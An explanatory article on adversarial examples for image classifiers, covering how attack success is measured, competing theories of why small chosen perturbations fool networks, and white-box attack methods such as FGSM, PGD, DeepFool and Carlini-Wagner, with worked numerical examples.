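# Generating Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers: Noise-Based and Reinforcement-Learning Methods

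## What is an adversarial example, and how is an attack's success measured?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier misclassify it. For images, the change is usually small, so a person still sees a dog in the altered photograph while the classifier gives it a different label than it gave the original. The difference between the two images is called the perturbation, or noise. An attack is a procedure for finding a perturbation, and the classifier under attack is the victim model.

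The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Research on fooling machine-learning systems is older. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, cite work going back to 2004.

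One reason to study adversarial examples is security, since someone may use them to get a prohibited picture past a content filter. Carlini and colleagues give another reason, which is to test how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

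### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by weights fixed during training, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the last of these layers produces one number zᵢ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

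pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs the first class. Papers on attacks use "scores" to mean either logits or probabilities.

A loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In the example, cross-entropy is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third.

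The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. To train a network, developers use the gradient with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which does this in a single step.

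### Two ways to pose the problem

Let x be the original image, y its true label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. Most attacks try to solve one of two optimisation problems, which Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, call Max Loss and Min Norm:

Max Loss: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Min Norm: minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in some norm, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. In both problems, the values of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

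A Max Loss attack succeeds on an image if it changes the label within a fixed budget. A high loss is not enough, because even the largest loss the budget permits may leave the label correct. A Min Norm attack gives a distance for each image. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an unlimited budget every attack should eventually succeed, if only by turning the image into a real picture of something else, so the number to report is the mean or median distance. The success rate at any budget is the fraction of images whose distance falls below it.

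Neural networks are not convex functions, so in practice attackers can only approximate the solution to either problem. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the image has no adversarial example nearby.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes three definitions of "misclassifies" in use. The new label may have to differ from the classifier's own earlier label, from the true label of the original image, or from the true label of the altered image. The three definitions agree when the classifier labeled the original image correctly and the change is too small to alter what the image shows. They can differ on images that the classifier already had wrong, and those images also cause problems in the statistics.

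### Norms and budgets

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, although Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel with all three colour values changed counts once. For example, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ0 norm of 2.

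None of these budgets closely matches human perception, and real attackers need not stay within them. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets "highly limited" but defend them, arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

The significance of a given budget depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Attack papers usually use 1,000 of its classes, with images at a size such as 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

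A success rate measured with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can't be compared directly with one measured with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, because each budget allows perturbations that the other rules out. Domico and colleagues use the ℓ2 budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by up to eight brightness levels. Changing them all by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about six times the ℓ2 budget. Spread evenly over the image, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of only about 1.4 levels per value. But it also allows the attacker to change a single value by 76 levels, far more than the eight allowed under the ℓ∞ budget. The gap would be wider on an ImageNet image, where an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 12.2.

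When the budget is very small, saving the picture can erase the attacker's changes. Image files store whole brightness levels, so saving rounds away any change of less than half a level. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that several studies nonetheless test their attacks on unrounded numbers. They recommend saving every example as a PNG or JPG file before testing it.

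Success at a single budget is also weak evidence for a comparison. Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole curve of success against budget, partly because mistakes show up in the curve. Success should never fall as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so if a defence still beats random guessing there, the attack used to test it is broken.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

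An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a specific label chosen in advance, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) counts any other label as a failure, even if it is wrong. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another, while a targeted attack with a random target has to produce one particular class out of the 999 incorrect ones.

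An attack's measured success also depends on which wrong label it targets. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, which uses a random wrong label, along with the easiest and hardest targets for each image. The easiest-target result makes an attack on a poor classifier look stronger than it is. If the classifier is right only 80% of the time, the other 20% of images require no change.

Attacks also differ in what they need from the victim. Wang and colleagues use the following four categories, which are now standard.

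- A white-box attack uses the victim's parameters and gradients.
- A score-based attack uses only the probabilities or logits that the victim returns for each image submitted.
- A decision-based attack uses only the top label.
- A transfer attack uses nothing from the victim. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker holds, and then tries the result on the victim.

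In score-based and decision-based attacks, the attacker queries the victim, submitting one image per query and observing the answer. "Black-box" covers every kind of access except white-box. It applies both to an attacker who receives 10,000 sets of probabilities and to one who receives no answers at all, so the term is not very informative without the finer category.

Some query-based attacks use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and numerical feedback. The program is called the agent, and here it is the attacker. The state is the information available to the agent at each step, which in Domico and colleagues' attack is the current image, its true label and the victim's probabilities. The agent then chooses an action, such as changing five of the image's values by small amounts, and receives a number called the reward, for example the drop in the log-probability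 of the true label. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which training adjusts to increase the total reward.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns the target label. Deciding which images to count is difficult.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images the classifier first got right, so the success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, so if the 100 original errors stay wrong, the rate is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. An attack that changed no predictions would score 0% by the first formula and 10% by the second.

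Domico and colleagues acknowledge this floor, noting that their success rate at a budget of zero equals the victim's ordinary error rate. Their CIFAR-10 victims are between 94.7% and 97.9% accurate, so the floor is at most 5.3 percentage points, which is small compared with success rates of 50% or 60%. Many defended classifiers are less accurate, and for them the floor could be a large part of the success rate.

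*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that some papers also require an attack to finish within a fixed number of queries to count as successful. It cites reported success rates of 92.2% and 100% for two attacks on the same ImageNet classifier. Readers can't rank the two attacks from these rates without knowing the limits placed on each.

Robust accuracy looks at the same events from the defender's side. It is the share of all images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If the success rate covers only images that were right at first, then

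robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. In the example this is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. A second classifier with 60% clean accuracy and a 30% success rate against it looks sturdier by success rate, but it gets only 42% of images right under attack.

Robust accuracy is defined as accuracy under the worst perturbation that the budget allows, but researchers measure it with whatever attack they have, and a weak attack overstates it. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) compare attacks on one well-known classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its measured robust accuracy was 91.47% under a score-based attack called SignHunter, 88.25% under their own score-based attack, and 88.13% under the best white-box attack then known. Every such figure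 is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want results combined image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack tried. For example, if two attacks each cause errors on 40% of the images, robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but 20% against both if the errors fall on different images.

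A claim can therefore be tested only if it includes the norm, the perturbation budget and the attacker's level of access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example with all three: 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031, made by an attacker with full white-box access.

### Query counts

For query-based attacks, papers report the average or median number of queries per image alongside the success rate. These figures usually cover only successful attacks, and leaving out the failures can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

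An attack's average query count can mislead when it covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack with an attack called SimBA on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. SimBA's average left out the images on which it failed. Square Attack succeeded on many of those images, but slowly, which raised its average. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

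Another way to compare the attacks fairly is to count each failure as the full 10,000 queries. With the same figures, the average is then roughly 1,700 queries per image for Square Attack and 4,000 for SimBA, but these averages depend heavily on the query limit the experimenters chose.

The median query count can also mislead, because it doesn't show how long the hardest images take. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 needed a median of 11 queries but an average of 73, because a minority of images took far longer than the rest. The median is the more useful measure for an attacker who needs any one image to get through, but an attacker who needs a whole batch to get through will use closer to the average number of queries per image.

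## Why does chosen noise fool a classifier when random noise of the same size does not?

Random noise raises some pixel values and lowers others without regard to how the classifier uses them, so its effects mostly cancel. Chosen noise changes each value in the direction that moves the classifier toward a wrong answer, so thousands of tiny effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this argument for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Researchers disagree about how well the argument explains the behaviour of deep networks, and they have proposed several other explanations, most of which are compatible with it.

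### The linear argument

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and chooses one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best with δ = ε·sign(w), which raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. (To lower the score, the attacker reverses the signs.) Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score shifts by

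ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Now let a coin flip decide whether each value goes up or down by ε. The contributions average zero, and the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

which is ε times the Euclidean length of w. The two perturbations are equally large in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. But if all the weights have the same magnitude, the chosen one moves the score √n times as far. That is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

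For example, if the weights have magnitude 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, chosen noise shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.96, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.017. Chosen noise would therefore overturn a score of 0.5 in favour of the right class, which random noise would almost never do.

Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio drops to about 0.8√n, and if only one pixel matters, it drops to 1. The attacker's advantage comes from the classifier spreading its weight over many inputs.

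Real linear classifiers fail this way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Chosen noise with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99%.

### Are deep networks linear enough?

Over short distances, many deep networks are approximately weighted sums. They usually use the ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the logit's gradient takes the place of w.

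If this account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between models, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. The 2014 paper tested this by giving examples made on a deep network to two shallow classifiers. When both models erred, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored prototypes, did so 54.3% of the time.

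The account also predicts that training on random noise will be a poor defence, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. A network trained with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the account's main assumption. It traced the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign example and found that the line crosses many linear regions, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The network therefore does not apply the same weighted sum to the image and its adversarial example, which rules out the strict version of the account. But the number of regions shows how often the slope changes, not by how much, so the network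 could still be nearly linear along that line.

A more serious objection is that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

### Errors in Gaussian noise

Enough random noise also fools classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used those failures to predict how close the nearest adversarial example should be (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019).

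Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its typical Euclidean length is σ√n. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane at distance d, only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. If a share μ of noisy copies ends up beyond the plane, then

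d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks fit this picture. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an iterated gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the flat-plane prediction. This is the best evidence that networks are linear enough for the 2014 argument, however many regions lie between an image and its nearest error.

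The formula fits some images only loosely. When noise of length 31 was added to a panda photograph, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves part of the link between errors under random noise and adversarial examples. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, where μ is below one half and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. This doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image.

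A defence that pushes errors further from an image should also reduce errors in random noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. They also found that training on Gaussian noise gave moderate protection against small adversarial perturbations. Their noise was much longer than the perturbations it guarded against, up to a length of about 22 on CIFAR-10, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2014 result. Randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, also relies on the link between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error.

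One known exception is an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that resists small perturbations but does no better in noise, so a noise test could reject a sound defence. The account also makes no prediction about transfer and, as Ilyas and colleagues note, does not explain why networks err in noise.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists argue that nearby errors are unavoidable in high dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Almost all of that surface lies near the equator, so most points are close to any cap that covers even 1% of the surface. The paper proves that, for any model, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of reasoning to images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

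These theorems depend on assumptions about the data. One version, according to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, requires the probability density of each class to stay bounded as the number of pixels grows. Photographs may well violate this, since they fill only a thin, highly structured part of the space of possible images. The theorems also apply to any classifier, including a person, so if their conditions held for photographs at the usual budgets, people would be fooled too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, concludes that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

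Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the geometry of the classifier instead of the data. For each class, they considered the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%, then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Because the set extends in nearly every dimension, it passes close to almost any image.

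This account predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, and results from 18 networks fit that prediction. Even the most robust network had about 250 dimensions, so on this account a defence would still have to reduce the dimension much further. But the test is partly circular, because the measured dimension partly reflects fragility itself. The random starting images spread over all 3,072 dimensions, and a fragile network becomes confident after a short step, so its samples keep most of that spread. The account also doesn't explain why the same perturbation should work on two different networks.

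### Predictive features that people do not use

These explanations don't account for why a network is sensitive to some directions and not others. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the network has learned real patterns in the data that people don't see. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that isn't robust is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds.

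Their main experiment trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 training images and chose a target class for each.
2. They perturbed each image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network assign it to the target class.
3. They relabelled the image with that target. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

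With random targets, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might have the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like would get the test images wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain information that helps to classify real photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) ran a similar test on five sets of medical images and also found such features.

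Different networks trained on similar data should find the same patterns, so adversarial examples should transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made examples designed to fool one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Training on those examples gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These examples, which the researchers call "adversarial bugs", seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

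Bugs are common only at very small budgets. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful example changed the outputs of four sister networks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the examples had little effect on the sister networks, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. At the budgets most papers use, attacks on ordinary networks therefore mostly manipulate shared features.

The theory has been less successful as a guide to defence. It suggests removing non-robust features from the training data, and Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset limited to the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this dataset gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. In Crawford and colleagues' version, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the filtered data gave only 2.0%,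 compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their tests suggest that the network still learns non-robust features from the filtered images.

Researchers also disagree about how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful beyond the supervised training that produced them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs, including some that robust networks classify better.

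### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, and that a network can store more features than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. When it does, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

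On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference between them stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that they all push the target feature in the same direction. These small effects add up, just as small pixel changes do in the linear argument.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Their evidence from a real ImageNet network was only indirect. A tool for separating superposed features worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. They could not change superposition in the real network to see whether its robustness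 changed.

On this view, making a network more robust by removing superposition reduces the number of features it can store. Adversarial examples should also transfer better between networks that arrange their features alike. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction on small artificial classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They varied the correlations in the training data, which control how similarly separate networks arrange their features. Transfer rose from 5% with unrelated arrangements to 33% with partly similar ones and 98% with nearly identical ones. When the hidden layer had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

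The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and forced the last layer through a narrow bottleneck. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes, but the network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that these tests measure overlap only in the final layer and not among the features inside the network.

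Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features, adversarial training discarded all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones. But the setup made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget, set at a tenth of the average input length, was several times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping it would have been of little use to the network.

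## How is the noise computed when the attacker knows the model?

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to every pixel value. This takes one forward pass, which produces the scores, and one backward pass, the same back-propagation used in training. White-box attacks differ in their loss, their number of steps and how they keep the perturbation small. The fast gradient sign method and its iterated forms solve the Max Loss problem, with a fixed budget for the perturbation. DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack and most of the sparse attacks described here are designed to find the smallest perturbation that works, which is the Min Norm problem.

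### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds the perturbation

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sign turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derived the formula by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near x, so that the gradient takes the place of the weights in the linear argument. This is exactly right for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, and an approximation for deep networks. The cost is a single gradient.

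For example, take an image of four pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier with three classes:

- cat has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and a bias, or added constant, of 0.3
- dog has weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) and a bias of 0
- fox has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and a bias of −0.1

The weights cancel on a uniform image, so the scores equal the biases and the label is cat. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the probability-weighted average of the three weight vectors, minus the weight vector for cat. It equals (−0.61, 1.17, −1.17, 0.61), with signs (−, +, −, +).

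With ε = 0.04, the new image is (0.46, 0.54, 0.46, 0.54). Each pixel's change lowers the cat score by 0.04 and raises the dog score by 0.04, while the four effects on the fox score cancel. The model now classifies the image as a dog, with a score of 0.16 against 0.14 for cat. Any ε above 0.0375 would have changed the classification.

The attacker did not choose dog. To reach a chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead of the true label, and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

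δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The untargeted step makes the true label less likely, while the targeted step makes the target label t more likely. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the targeted form as one step of gradient descent on the loss for t.

If the target is fox, the gradient is (−0.61, −0.83, 0.83, 0.61), so the step goes in the opposite direction, (+, +, −, −). A step of size ε raises the fox score by 4ε and doesn't change the other two scores. The fox score starts 0.4 below the cat score, so ε has to exceed 0.1 for fox to overtake cat.

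| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | cat |
| Untargeted step of 0.04, direction (−, +, −, +) | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.10 | dog |
| Targeted step of 0.04, direction (+, +, −, −) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.06 | cat |
| Targeted step of 0.11, direction (+, +, −, −) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.34 | fox |

No other direction would reach fox with a smaller ℓ∞ budget, because the gap between fox and cat depends only on the second and third pixels, and changing either by 0.1 closes it by at most 0.2.

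The straight-line approximation fails quickly on deep networks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget of only two brightness levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels made little further difference. The gradient is computed at the original image, so it becomes unreliable when the step is large.

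### Many steps: I-FGSM and projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues' version, usually known as I-FGSM, starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. They set α to one brightness level and took 10 steps when ε was 8 levels and 20 steps when it was 16. Each step requires computing one gradient.

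Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often only make the network confuse similar classes, so Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which changes the image to lower the loss for a chosen class. For each image, they chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Even with fairly small limits on the noise, the attack made the network misclassify most images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack of this kind. It proceeds as follows:

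1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, that is, replace it with the nearest allowed image.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. If time allows, restart from other random points and keep the best result.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the same clipping as in I-FGSM. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The attacker also usually steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of using only its signs.

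The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 8, so a pixel value may have to move up to 16 levels to cross the allowed range. They used seven steps in training, which cover at most 14 levels. Their strongest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps, which can cover up to 40 levels, more than enough to cross the range.

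Gradient ascent can get stuck at a low local maximum, and the loss of a deep network has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD. Their experiments can't rule out a rare high maximum that every run missed.

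Restarts and extra steps matter more when the network is harder to fool. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM and 93.2% against one run of 40 PGD steps. Twenty runs of 100 steps, or 2,000 gradients per image, lowered its accuracy to 89.3%. Some later variants add momentum, mainly to help examples transfer to other models. Others adjust the step size automatically, as in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

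### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

PGD normally uses much of its budget even when a smaller perturbation would change the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest perturbation, measured by ℓ2 length, that changes the label.

For a linear classifier, this is a problem in geometry. The boundary between the current label c and another label k is a flat surface, at a distance of

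dₖ = (z_c − zₖ) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖₂

where z is a score and w a weight vector. DeepFool computes this distance for every other label, picks the nearest boundary and goes straight to it. In the four-pixel example, dog is 0.3/4 = 0.075 away and fox is 0.4/2.83 = 0.141 away. DeepFool therefore heads for dog, moving each pixel by 0.0375. This lands exactly on the boundary, so the last step multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push it across.

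A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool uses a linear approximation around the current image, with the gradients of the class scores as the weights. It steps to the nearest boundary of this approximation and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It has no targeted form because it always moves toward the nearest label. The full version computes a gradient for every class at each iteration, but it needs far fewer iterations than a general optimiser. Because the method is greedy, it may not find the smallest perturbation.

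On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the length of the image, compared with 2.4% for Szegedy and colleagues' original method and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per example on a 2015 laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for the original method and 0.18 for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations averaged 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, though, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them, and measured the perturbations in ℓ2 length, while FGSM is designed for a different norm.

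### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had combined the two aims of the Min Norm problem, a small perturbation and a wrong label, into one sum, and then minimised the sum with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner kept this idea and changed the loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the margin loss

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

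With κ = 0, f is the margin by which the largest other logit exceeds the logit of the target t, and it falls to zero once the target's logit matches it. In the four-pixel example with fox as the target, f starts at 0.4. A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until the target's logit is larger than every other logit by at least κ, which produces more confident misclassifications. For an untargeted attack, the margin becomes the true label's logit minus the largest other logit.

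Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the choice strongly affected the attack's success. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, attacks using the margin between logits reached a randomly chosen target class on every image, while attacks using the same margin between probabilities succeeded on only 44%. Softmax makes the target's probability almost flat near the original image, so the gradient of a loss based on it is close to zero at first. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example.

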